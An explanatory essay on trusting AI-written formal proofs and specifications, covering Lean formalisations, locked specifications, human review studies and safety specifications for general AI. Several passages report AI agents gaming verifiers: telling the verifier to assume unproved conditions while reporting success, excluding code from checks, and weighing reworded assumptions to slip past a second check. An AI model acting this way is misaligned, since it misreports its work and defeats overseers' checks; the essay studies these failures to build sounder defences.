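OpenAI was more explicit in December, when it released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to it under smooth maps. The Lean theorem states exactly that the conjecture is false, which one counterexample is enough to prove. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the release note lists claims that the theorem doesn't cover, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist. The Lean proof also differs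 from the proof in the main paper, so it confirms that a counterexample exists but doesn't check the paper's argument.

### A five-line theorem with 5,600 lines of definitions

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Mathematicians classified them in a proof of about 15,000 pages. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

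In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom reports that its AI agents formalised this classification in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The statement of the theorem takes up only five lines, but they refer to definitions of every family and every sporadic group, and Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups.

The definitions come from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard found that the file with the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

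| Theorem | Length of the Lean project | Definitions to review beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | None |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | Statement only | Over 10,000 lines |

How hard a result is to review therefore depends little on the length of its proof. A short statement is easy to review only if its definitions are already trustworthy. The same statement can be right or wrong depending on definitions that appear elsewhere, and *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes test cases that nobody can settle without those definitions.

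Comparator doesn't solve this problem, because a challenge file for the classification would have to contain or import the 5,600 lines, and a match would show only that both files use the same definitions. Comparing them with a second set of definitions would be more useful. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. If somebody proved in Lean that Axiom's versions are the same groups as Höhn's, a mistake would survive only if both sets of definitions contained it.

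Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's formalisations, whereas Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. But the experts could be satisfied without having read all of Axiom's definitions.

### Whether a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its code proves it. This sounds circular, since a proof is only ever a proof of the statement as written. But it is a reasonable argument for some kinds of mistake. The theorem has roughly this form:

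$$G \text{ is a finite simple group} \;\Rightarrow\; G \text{ is on the list}$$

Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. A proof therefore rules out any mistake that leaves a real group off the list.

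It doesn't rule out a list that includes too much. In an extreme case, one entry could be defined so loosely that every finite simple group fits it. The theorem would then be trivial, and Lean would accept it.

This makes the review easier, because people can concentrate on looking for loose definitions. If the infinite families are right and each of the 26 sporadic entries describes only one group, the proof guarantees that every entry is correct, because the 26 entries have to cover 26 different groups. A reviewer would still have to check the families, but wouldn't have to confirm that every complicated construction produces the intended sporadic group.

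How much a proof should raise confidence that a formal statement is right depends on which mistakes the statement's author tends to make. Suppose a statement has a 90% chance of being right, an 8% chance of being false by accident and a 2% chance of being true but too weak. If an AI system can prove every true statement, then finding a proof rules out the 8%, and the chance of a mistake falls from 10% to about 2%. If the statement instead has a 2% chance of being false and an 8% chance of being too weak, a proof lowers the chance of a mistake only to about 8%.

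An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could easily be in the second position. The specialised translators in FaithformBench tended to make false steps provable, and Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken its statement. Buzzard's argument is therefore stronger for an honest translation than for one adjusted until it could be proved.

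The most extreme mistakes in stating the theorem are easier to detect because the theorem is hard to prove. If a loose definition had made the classification trivial, a short proof would exist, and a capable prover might find it. Reviewers could also look for one, much as AlphaVerus prompted a model to satisfy each specification with a very simple program. The 43.1 million lines are weaker evidence against such a mistake than they appear, because agents that follow a published proof may write out all of it even if a shortcut exists.

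Axiom's experience shows that proving exposes mistakes. Its agents found 34 noteworthy places where they had to depart from the published argument, along with many smaller problems, such as missing conditions. A missing condition usually makes a statement false, so the proof can't be completed until somebody restores it. An unnecessary condition doesn't block the proof, because it makes the statement weaker and easier to prove.

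An unproved conjecture lacks even this protection. The formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still a proposed addition to a Google DeepMind collection when Buzzard described it in November. Its definitions run to more than 10,000 lines, and there is no proof to show that they are at least not too strong. Until there is one, reviewers can read the definitions and use them to prove simpler facts that mathematicians already know, as Mathlib's contributors did for the zeta function.

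## Freezing the specification before the AI starts work

People had stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean years before Claude proved it, so Claude could not influence the statement. New software rarely comes with a formal specification, and AI agents now often write the first draft. People can review that draft and lock it before other agents write any code, so that no agent can make its own task easier by changing the specification.

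*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project that didn't freeze its specifications. Agents running GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote security software, including its specifications, in SPARK, a language with its own verifier. One agent couldn't prove some of the conditions for an encryption algorithm, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and banned the practice. An agent then excluded code from verification in many places. Philipp couldn't ban exclusions outright because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

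Locking the specification would not have prevented another fault in the same project. An agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, that combined the inputs to an encryption key in the wrong order. The proof succeeded because the specification required only that the code be free of errors such as reading outside an array. A test with OpenSSH, a separate and widely used implementation, revealed the mistake when the first encrypted message failed.

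### Dividing the work

Philipp's next project, from November 2026, freezes the specification before its agents start work. The agents built checkers for the answers of solvers such as z3. The solver writes a certificate, a step-by-step argument that no counterexample exists, and the checker accepts the answer only if every step the argument depends on is valid.

The agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every line of code and proof. The work proceeds as follows:

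1. Philipp decides what to build.
2. Agents write a specification in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and prove that its checking rules never accept a false answer.
3. He reads the specification to see whether it says what he meant. Separate reviewing agents search for counterexamples, which become permanent tests.
4. The project locks the specification, and software refuses attempts by the implementing agents to change it.
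5. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust. Verus verifies it against a line-by-line copy of the specification.
6. Another agent reruns every check from a clean start before the project adopts the result.

An implementing agent that finds the specification unworkable can report a conflict, with evidence, but can't edit the specification to resolve it.

This leaves a person with about 5,100 lines of specification to read, including the copies for Verus, out of roughly 132,000 lines that agents wrote in Isabelle and Rust. That is still a lot of logic to read closely. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, argues that engineers can stop reading code once a machine has proved that it meets its specification, and gives an example specification of only 25 lines.

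### Integrity and adequacy

Locking ensures that the verifier uses the same specification that people reviewed (integrity), but not that the specification says what people wanted (adequacy). Locking the upper-bound specification for the largest-number program would stop agents from weakening it further, but the specification would still accept wrong answers.

The main requirement for Philipp's simplest checker is also one-sided. If F is the formula that describes the possible counterexamples, and P is a certificate, it says:

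$$\text{the checker accepts } P \text{ for } F \;\Rightarrow\; F \text{ has no solution}$$

A checker that rejects every certificate meets this requirement. Philipp accepts this because a wrong rejection makes the checker less useful but never leads anyone to trust a false answer. However, only 14 worked examples and the project's benchmarks test whether the checker accepts the certificates it should.

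A locked specification can also leave out something users need. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects in Lean, with specifications the agents couldn't edit. One project finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs, using an efficient method that is hard to verify. Three of the four agent setups replaced that method with one that tries every possible assignment. The replacement meets all 19 specifications, none of which limits the running time, but for 20 workers and 20 jobs it would have to compare about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

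Letting agents report conflicts helps expose overly strong specifications, but not weak ones. Ye and colleagues ask agents for formal evidence, which can be a Lean proof that no program meets a specification, that several specifications contradict one another, or that the project's own reference program fails one. While the team was preparing the benchmark, this process exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the projects. Most had a mistranslated definition or lacked a necessary condition.

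One fault that human reviewers had missed involved Base64, a way of writing data as text. One specification required the program to treat "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the computer's character table, a range that includes "=". An agent proved that no program could do both, and the team added an exception for "=". Ye and colleagues acknowledge that passing this kind of audit doesn't show that a specification is right.

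Freezing a specification does little good if nobody has examined it carefully first. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a project that changed 189 files in a codebase of 717,000 lines. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol wrote a specification and revised it in 14 rounds against the existing code. After the operator froze the specification, the model wrote patches and checked them against it in 17 more rounds. The operator had only skimmed the specification, and nobody inspected the patches. The repeated checks could make the code match the specification, but they couldn't show that the specification was what the operator wanted.

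### What review found before and after the lock

In Philipp's project, reviewers found serious faults in work that had passed the agents' own checks. One specification describes the intermediate language Verus uses to state what it has to prove. A validator relies on this description to check that z3 receives the intended query.

The specification went through six independent reviews before the project locked it, and it failed four of them. The validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a complete example in which two parts of the system interpreted the same text differently, and the system certified a false result. Locking the first draft would have preserved these faults.

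Another review looked at a parser, the code that turns an input file into the formula a checker works on. If a parser misreads the file, the checker can prove something true about the wrong formula. For example, "x ≥ 5 and x ≤ 5" has the solution x = 5, but if a parser reads "≥" as ">", the formula has no solution.

No person had read this parser, and the project had no second version to compare it with. The review found no fault in how the parser translated its input, but 15 of 18 deliberately altered copies passed the agents' original tests. Three of those 15 could have led the checker to accept false answers, including one that confused ">" with "≥". The project has since added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

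Of 492 mutants of the verified code, 396 failed verification, as they should. An agent classified the 96 that passed. It found that 32 differed from the original only by rejecting more certificates, which the specification allows, and 10 behaved exactly like the original.

The most worrying surviving mutants affected the final message. The proof covered the checker's decision but not what it printed, so a mutant could correctly reject a certificate and then print "verified". Philipp's agents extended the proof to cover the step that chooses the message, and all 23 mutants of this kind then failed. The code that prints the chosen message remains part of the trusted base.

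Adequacy is harder to test because it has no fixed standard. The project compared the results implied by one specification with an existing solver's results on 958 small programs, and they agreed every time. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the project also found other programs on which that solver gives wrong answers. Published standards can be wrong too. The standard for solver input files defines one operation with a misplaced parenthesis, so the project had to work out the intended meaning and record the difference.

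### Simpler ways to protect a specification

If someone trustworthy has already written the specification, protecting it can be simpler. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs for fixed specifications. Software extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. Changes in layout or order don't matter. If a clause is weaker, stronger, missing or new, the submission fails even if the verifier accepts it.

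A second check looks for statements that make the verifier assume something instead of proving it. Both kinds of cheating score worse than an honest failure.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption added | −2 or lower |

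The largest model's rate of failing these checks fell to nearly zero on one benchmark, and to 0.4% of submissions on the other when it had to write both code and proof.

Ye and colleagues use markers in each file to show which parts an agent may fill in. The grader copies only those parts into a fresh copy of the original project. This discards changes made anywhere else, so the grader doesn't need to detect changes to the specification. This is more robust than trying to block every forbidden edit while the agent works.

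A specification's meaning can change even when its text is frozen, if the agent can define the symbols used in that text. In Lean, an agent could define "≤" for some kind of number so that it always holds, and a specification that uses "≤" would then require nothing. Ye and colleagues therefore screen the agent's own definitions with fixed rules and an LLM judge.

A specification with blanks for the solver to fill in has a similar weakness. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by supplying an equivalent statement. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could supply the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. The documentation says someone or something else must always check such answers.

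Both simpler methods protect integrity as well as Philipp's lock does, and probably better. His project adds a procedure for reviewing agent-written specifications, which is necessary when no trusted original exists.

### Publishing what remains trusted

Philipp's project also publishes a trust manifest with each result. It lists every unproved assumption, every trusted parser, the code that prints results, and every tool whose output nobody checks, and gives a reason for each. A separate tool searches the code for skipped proofs and reports an error if they don't match the manifest.

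*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) shows why such lists are useful. The title is Kobeissi's term for verification that covers less than it appears to. A related post, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), reports sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects from a developer that described its work as formally verified. The causes included wrong specifications and unverified code around the verified parts. An accurate list would have disclosed the unverified code and the need to trust the specifications, but it couldn't have shown that the specifications were wrong.

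Philipp's list of what must still be trusted includes about 9,800 lines of parsers, output code and tools that enforce the project's rules, nearly twice the length of the specifications he reviewed. No person reviewed any of this code, although the checkers verify the output of some parts. The Lean Language Reference gives a much shorter list for its strictest check on a proof: Lean's logic and kernel, the comparison tool, the isolated environment for running untrusted code, and the assumption that nobody made a mistake in the theorem's statement.

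### Honest mistakes and deliberate weakening

When Philipp tested the project's own safeguards, the verified checkers held up, but he found and fixed gaps in the tools that enforce the project's rules. Those tools still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them. He leaves moving the safeguards beyond the agents' reach to future work.

The evidence comes from one author, Philipp, working on one laptop. The project certified every solver answer behind 20 pieces of Verus code, but three of these were the project's own checkers, nine came from an earlier tutorial by Philipp, and an agent wrote the other eight. The reviewing agents were independent only in that they couldn't see one another's work. Almost all of them ran the same model, so they may share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Philipp doesn't say how many faults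 he found himself, so the project shows little about how well a person reviews specifications.

His data also can't distinguish honest errors from gaming. The difference affects how long the safeguards will keep working, because an agent that games its task may look for a way around a new check, while one that makes honest mistakes won't.

Ma and colleagues recorded a clearer case of gaming. One of their tasks had a specification that no program could meet. The model worked this out and used an unproved assumption to get the verifier to accept its submission. When the second check rejected the submission, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a differently worded assumption would get through. The model could only fail or cheat because, unlike agents in the projects of Philipp and of Ye and colleagues, it had no way to report that the task was impossible.

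## Can people review specifications reliably?

The main argument for trusting AI-written proofs is that people have to read only the specification, which is much shorter than the code and proof together. This assumes that a careful reader can tell a faithful specification from a faulty one, which researchers have often taken for granted. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers claiming that people can easily interpret specifications written in temporal logic, a family of languages for stating how things may change over time. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone except their own authors.

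### Judging rules for a robot

Siu and colleagues tested how well 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could review specifications. Participants saw the map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification for a robot's movements. To win, the robot had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into an opponent. Participants had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win, allowed a path that loses, or was impossible for any path to satisfy. Each person judged 30 cases after some practice questions and earned more money for each correct answer.

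The average score was 45%. Half of the cases in the pool guaranteed a win, so answering "guaranteed win" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to err toward that answer, and were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning path. This bias matters because a specification that allows a losing path is weak, and a verifier doesn't report weak specifications.

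Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident even when they were wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, decision trees and English, though participants preferred the English.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples improves people's judgement. The 55 participants played a similar game with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Two groups had to draw paths on the map that obeyed the specification, either three winning paths to approve it or one losing path to reject it. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

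| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. Three winning paths are also poor evidence that a specification is sound, because a weak one can allow many winning paths as well as losing ones. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. They seem to have understood the rules but missed the losing paths they allowed. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

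These scores probably understate what professional reviewers can do, because most participants were new to the task and movement over time may be harder to reason about than the output of a sorting program. But Siu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of students reading Z, a specification language closer to preconditions and postconditions. The students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time but incomplete descriptions of operations only 63% of the time.

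### Misreading short formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had already learned temporal logic. The project began after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake explaining the logic and nobody in the audience noticed.

People often have trouble with the word "until". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give the example "no cookie until the homework is done" in *Eventually, Understanding*. In linear temporal logic, this means that the homework eventually gets done and the child eats no cookie before then. Some people wrongly think a child who never does the homework and never eats a cookie satisfies the rule. Others wrongly think the child must eat a cookie as soon as the homework is done. In the 2022 study, about half of one class and nine of eleven students in a later class made the first mistake when translating formulas into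 English.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the work to more groups, including researchers at a specialist symposium. The table shows how often people in both studies gave wrong answers. The questions varied between groups, so small differences in error rates mean little.

| Group | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
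|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 40 students in a course on self-programming agents | 16% | 23% |
| 24 respondents from the symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students, before any teaching | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

Reading was easier than writing for every group, which supports having AI write specifications and people review them. Training also seems to help. After a lecture on the logic, the first cohort in the course on self-programming agents answered 92% of an earlier set of questions correctly.

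Even so, experienced researchers misdescribed about one formula in six, and these were single short formulas. If a reviewer has a 15% chance of misreading each clause of a specification, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of misreading at least one clause out of ten is about 80%. A misreading doesn't always hide a fault, and reviewers in practice can take more time and run examples, but even an expert has many chances to misread something in a specification of several thousand lines.

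### What a reviewer and a prover each found

An expert can find faults in specifications by checking them against a written description. In *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote Lean specifications and programs for 3,037 problems from the programming practice site LeetCode. One of the researchers then compared the results for 300 problems with the original descriptions, without AI help. The team confirmed errors in 22, some in the specifications and some in the programs.

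Fourteen of the 300 problems had errors in their specifications. Review found 12 of the 14 known errors and attempts to prove theorems found 5, with 3 found by both methods. The review figure overstates how reliable review is, because 9 of the errors are known only because the reviewer found them. The 5 errors found by proof attempts are a fairer test. The reviewer caught 3 of those, but 5 errors are too few for a firm estimate.

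The nine errors that only review found show how somebody can prove a theorem about a wrong specification. Each AuXSpec problem has two versions of its postcondition, a logical one that states what a correct answer is and a runnable one that a computer can test on examples. The team proved that the two agree:

$$\text{for every } x, y:\quad Pre(x) \Rightarrow \big(Post_{logical}(x,y) \Leftrightarrow Post_{runnable}(x,y)\big)$$

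For the largest-number program, suppose the logical version says that no element is greater than the result, and the runnable version goes through the list and checks the same thing. Neither version requires the result to be in the list, so both accept 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. They still agree on every input, so the theorem is true and can be proved. In the nine cases, the team had proved the theorem before the reviewer noticed that the specification didn't match the problem.

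One of the two errors that the reviewer missed came from the way Lean groups symbols. A clause seemed to have the first form below, but Lean read it as the second:

$$i < n \Rightarrow \big(A(i) \Leftrightarrow B(i)\big)$$

$$\big(i < n \Rightarrow A(i)\big) \Leftrightarrow B(i)$$

Suppose the task is to list the positions of the even numbers in a list of length n. A(i) means that the number at position i is even, and B(i) means that i is in the result. For a position past the end of the list, "i < n" is false, so the left side of the second formula is true and B(i) must be true. The result would then have to contain every position past the end, which no finite list can do, so the specification rejects every output, although a person reading the text would see nothing wrong.

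The team also reviewed 100 specifications from models it had trained, all of which had passed automatic tests and LLM judges. Two reviewers found 10 of them faulty, and they agreed on all 20 that they both read. Each faulty specification was too strong because it lacked a limit on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. The agreement is encouraging, but the reviewers could both have missed the same faults.

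### Labels, ratings and trust

People's overall impressions of a specification are less reliable than a search for specific faults. For example, experts labelled the common-elements specification "strong" although it was weak. According to Lahiri, automatic tests with altered outputs found three wrongly labelled specifications and two that copy-and-paste mistakes had made inconsistent, all of which the people labelling them had missed.

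Some studies of readers also measure impressions. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students to rate 70 pairs of C functions and specifications from 1 to 5. Specifications from the team's own tool averaged 4.07 for how well they captured what the program was meant to do, and those written by people averaged 3.95, a difference that wasn't significant. The study didn't test whether readers could find errors. In the automatic evaluation, which used a wider set of programs, the tool's specifications covered only about 76% of what the human-written ones required. A reader can easily give a high rating to a specification that is accurate but incomplete.

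People who trust the AI system more may review its specifications less reliably. Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, had 16 undergraduates write one specification without ChatGPT and a second with it. The students did no better with ChatGPT, and those who trusted it least tended to write better specifications. The sample is small, the tests took place in 2023 and 2024, and stronger students may have had more reason to distrust ChatGPT's answers.

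### Asking about examples instead of formulas

Most of the mistakes in these studies come from working out what a specification allows. Software can do much of that work and leave the user to judge the result. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, asks about concrete examples:

1. The user describes a program in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests.
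3. TiCoder gives priority to tests on which the candidates disagree.
4. The user says whether each test shows the right behaviour, or that the behaviour is undefined.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answers, and the approved tests remain as a partial specification.

Lahiri's example is a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The first two tests below come from his article, and the third, which checks order, is an addition. The columns show what a program would return under four readings of the request.

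| Reading | [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] | [3, 2] and [2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep repeats, in the first list's order | [2, 3] | [2, 2] | [3, 2] |
| Keep repeats, sorted | [2, 3] | [2, 2] | [2, 3] |
| Drop repeats, in the first list's order | [2, 3] | [2] | [3, 2] |
| Drop repeats, sorted | [2, 3] | [2] | [2, 3] |

Asking whether the first pair of lists should give [2, 3] doesn't separate any of these readings. Asking whether the second pair should give [2, 2] rules out half of them, and in Lahiri's example the user says no. Asking whether the third pair should give [3, 2] then leaves only one. A yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out at least half of the candidates only if it splits them evenly. Two such questions are enough to narrow four candidates to one, and ten are enough for about a thousand.

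In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84% and reduced their mental effort. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and had developers judge code instead of formal specifications. Still, the gain was much larger than the one Hurley and colleagues got by having people invent their own examples. One likely reason is that TiCoder chooses examples that expose a disagreement, while people tend to choose ones that confirm what they already believe.

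TiCoder can't reveal a misreading that all the candidates share. If every candidate for the temperature program treats 999 as a real reading, they all return the same output for [3, 999, 5], so TiCoder doesn't prompt the user about that input. Lahiri also notes that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

User-supplied examples can expose a weak specification without relying on disagreement between models. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Faria, Trigo and colleagues had models add specifications to 110 Dafny programs that came with tests. Dafny checks each test against the specification, not the code. In one draft for a program that finds a number in a list, the postcondition defined the meaning of −1 and of results of 0 or more, but it didn't rule out results such as −5. The program verified,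 but a test that searched [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2 and expected position 1 failed because the specification also allowed −5.

Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts, among which the tests exposed seven weak specifications whose programs had passed verification. To detect specifications that are too strong, the team also wrote statements that Dafny shouldn't be able to prove. For example, if positions 0 and 3 are equally acceptable results for the number 3 in a list, Dafny shouldn't be able to prove that the result is position 0.

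The evidence for translating specifications back into plain language is weaker. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the English versions didn't help significantly, but they followed the structure of the formulas almost word for word. Describing the simplest program that meets the specification, as Zeng and colleagues do, might work better, but they didn't test it on people.

### Whether review becomes the bottleneck

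The amount of reading that a specification saves a reviewer depends on the program. Faria and colleagues' 110 programs have 2,505 lines of code and tests, and 1,211 lines of specifications and other annotations. A reviewer can skip the annotations that only help the proof, but the team's binary search example still has five lines of specification for about a dozen lines of code. For small programs like this, most of the saving comes from not reading the proof. Proofs of correctness for the 300 AuXSpec problems have a median length of about 160 lines. The saving is much greater in a project like Philipp's, where specifications are about 4% of what the agents wrote.

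The volume of AI output is a more serious problem than the length of any one specification. AuXSpec's system took a median of 23 minutes per problem, at an average cost of $0.65, and it can work on many problems at once. At ten minutes each, the 2,737 problems that nobody reviewed would take a person more than 450 hours to review. Each of these problems has a proof that its two postconditions agree, but such proofs missed nine specification errors in the reviewed set. At the same rate, the unreviewed problems would contain about 80 more errors.

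Agents and LLM judges can take over some of the reviewing, and they will probably get better at it. Lahiri's argument for keeping people involved doesn't depend on how well these tools review. If a request to remove duplicates has two reasonable interpretations, no proof can settle which one the user wants. A better model may guess right more often, and a written standard or earlier decisions can settle some cases, but in the rest somebody has to ask the user.

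This is a narrower job than reviewing a whole specification. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study had to search for a path that the specification wrongly allowed, and software can often do that search better. Once somebody points out the path, it is easy to decide whether a robot that runs into an opponent has failed. The work of review would then grow with the number of real choices in a request instead of the number of lines in its specification. Lahiri gives the example of class invariants, properties that must hold throughout a software module. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions.

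A large system can still involve thousands of such choices, and users won't answer thousands of questions carefully. Lahiri therefore wants tools to rank questions by how many bugs the answers would prevent, and lists this among the unsolved problems.

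## Who would write the safety specification for a general AI system?

Someone who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list can say which duplicates should go. A general AI system that runs a power grid or gives medical advice affects many people who never asked it for anything, and they may disagree about what it should be allowed to do. In the gatekeeper design by Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier would check such a system's outputs against a safety specification, using a world model to predict the effects of each output. A person or an AI system would have to write both the specification and the world model.

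### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Specification | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody writes one |
| 1 | Overall judgements of whether the system is safe | A pool of human judges |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language | A black-box AI system decides what the rules mean |
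| 3 | Formal rules for a few limited properties | People write them by hand |
| 4 | Formal rules that refer to human concepts | Neural networks learn what the concepts refer to |
| 5 | Formal rules made up of many parts | AI writes the parts and people audit all of them |
| 6 | Formal rules for comprehensive safety | People write them by hand |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every situation | Not stated |

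AI-written rules with a human audit rank above hand-written rules that cover only a few properties, presumably because the AI's rules could cover much more. But the ranking assumes that each level works as intended. At level 5, that means the auditors catch the AI's mistakes, which people often failed to do in the experiments on reading specifications.

The paper also suggests that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise drafts, and find cases where two drafts disagree. In one example, AI replaces old software with a verified version by working out from the code what the software was meant to do. This could copy a bug into the specification, as happened when models wrote specifications for faulty C programs. In the paper's example, however, the AI also consults the software's users.

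Language models could write the world model too, as a program that includes probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that people could read such a program, and they expect the main difficulty to be making its predictions accurate. On their separate scale for world models, level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. Level 2 requires less, such as testing whether the AI gives enough weight to published scientific models.

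Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give people a larger role: they would stay in charge of the specification, with advanced AI helping to make sure that it leaves nothing out. AI would do most of the work of discovering an algorithm, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification, but it wouldn't be allowed to write the proof checker. Society would agree on safety standards, as it does for medicines, and powerful hardware would run only software with a proof that it meets them. Further rules, such as voting procedures, would control changes to the standards.

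A specification can be inadequate even when humans control it. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A launch system with that code could satisfy a specification that forbids launching without a valid code. They want AI to help find what a specification leaves out, so people would depend on AI for the part that is hardest to check.

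### From "this list is sorted" to "this action harms no one"

Anyone can tell whether a short list is sorted, so researchers can test a sorting specification on thousands of examples with known answers. Nobody could assemble a complete set of examples for harm, because some effects take years to appear, the worst actions can't be tried safely, and a powerful AI system may create situations that have never arisen before.

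People also disagree about what harm is. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Some cases would remain controversial even if everyone knew the facts. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model.

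An author can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions. An AI system could then find ways to keep the measure low while causing harm that it doesn't capture, much as Tan's model learned to satisfy "result >= 0" by always returning 0. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing a measure further. A specification could instead be learned from people's behaviour, but several sets of preferences can usually explain the same behaviour, and even unlimited data may not show which is right.

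### A flood that the world model leaves out

Suppose an AI system controls a dam and plans to release some water before a storm. The specification says that the release must not flood anyone. If M(a) is the set of outcomes that the world model allows after action a, the verifier approves a when this holds:

$$\text{for every outcome } w \in M(a) \text{ and every person } p \text{ in } w:\quad p \text{ is not flooded}$$

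In reality, releasing more than 200 cubic metres per second floods a campsite, and releasing more than 400 also floods a town. The table shows what the verifier does with three possible releases under three world models.

| World model includes | 150 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town and the campsite | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |
| Only the town | Approves | Approves | Rejects |
| No people | Approves | Approves | Approves |

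The specification has the same wording in every row, and the verifier makes no mistakes. If the model includes only the town, the verifier approves a release that floods the campsite. If the model includes no people, every release vacuously satisfies the specification, because there is nobody to flood. The same is true if the model contradicts itself, because it then allows no outcomes.

A world model therefore acts partly like a precondition, because the guarantee covers only the situations the model includes. An AI system that writes the model can weaken a specification even if the specification is locked. It could do this by accident, for example by working from a map that shows only permanent homes. If developers rewarded it for producing plans that pass, it would also have an incentive to leave people out of the model.

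Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to take account of errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with at least this probability:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 0.001, the result is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of ε, and someone who doesn't know about the campsite can't allow for it.

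They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup if observations contradict the model. This would help if the river rose faster than the model predicted. But if the only gauge were in the town, its readings could match the town-only model while the campsite flooded.

### Narrower specifications

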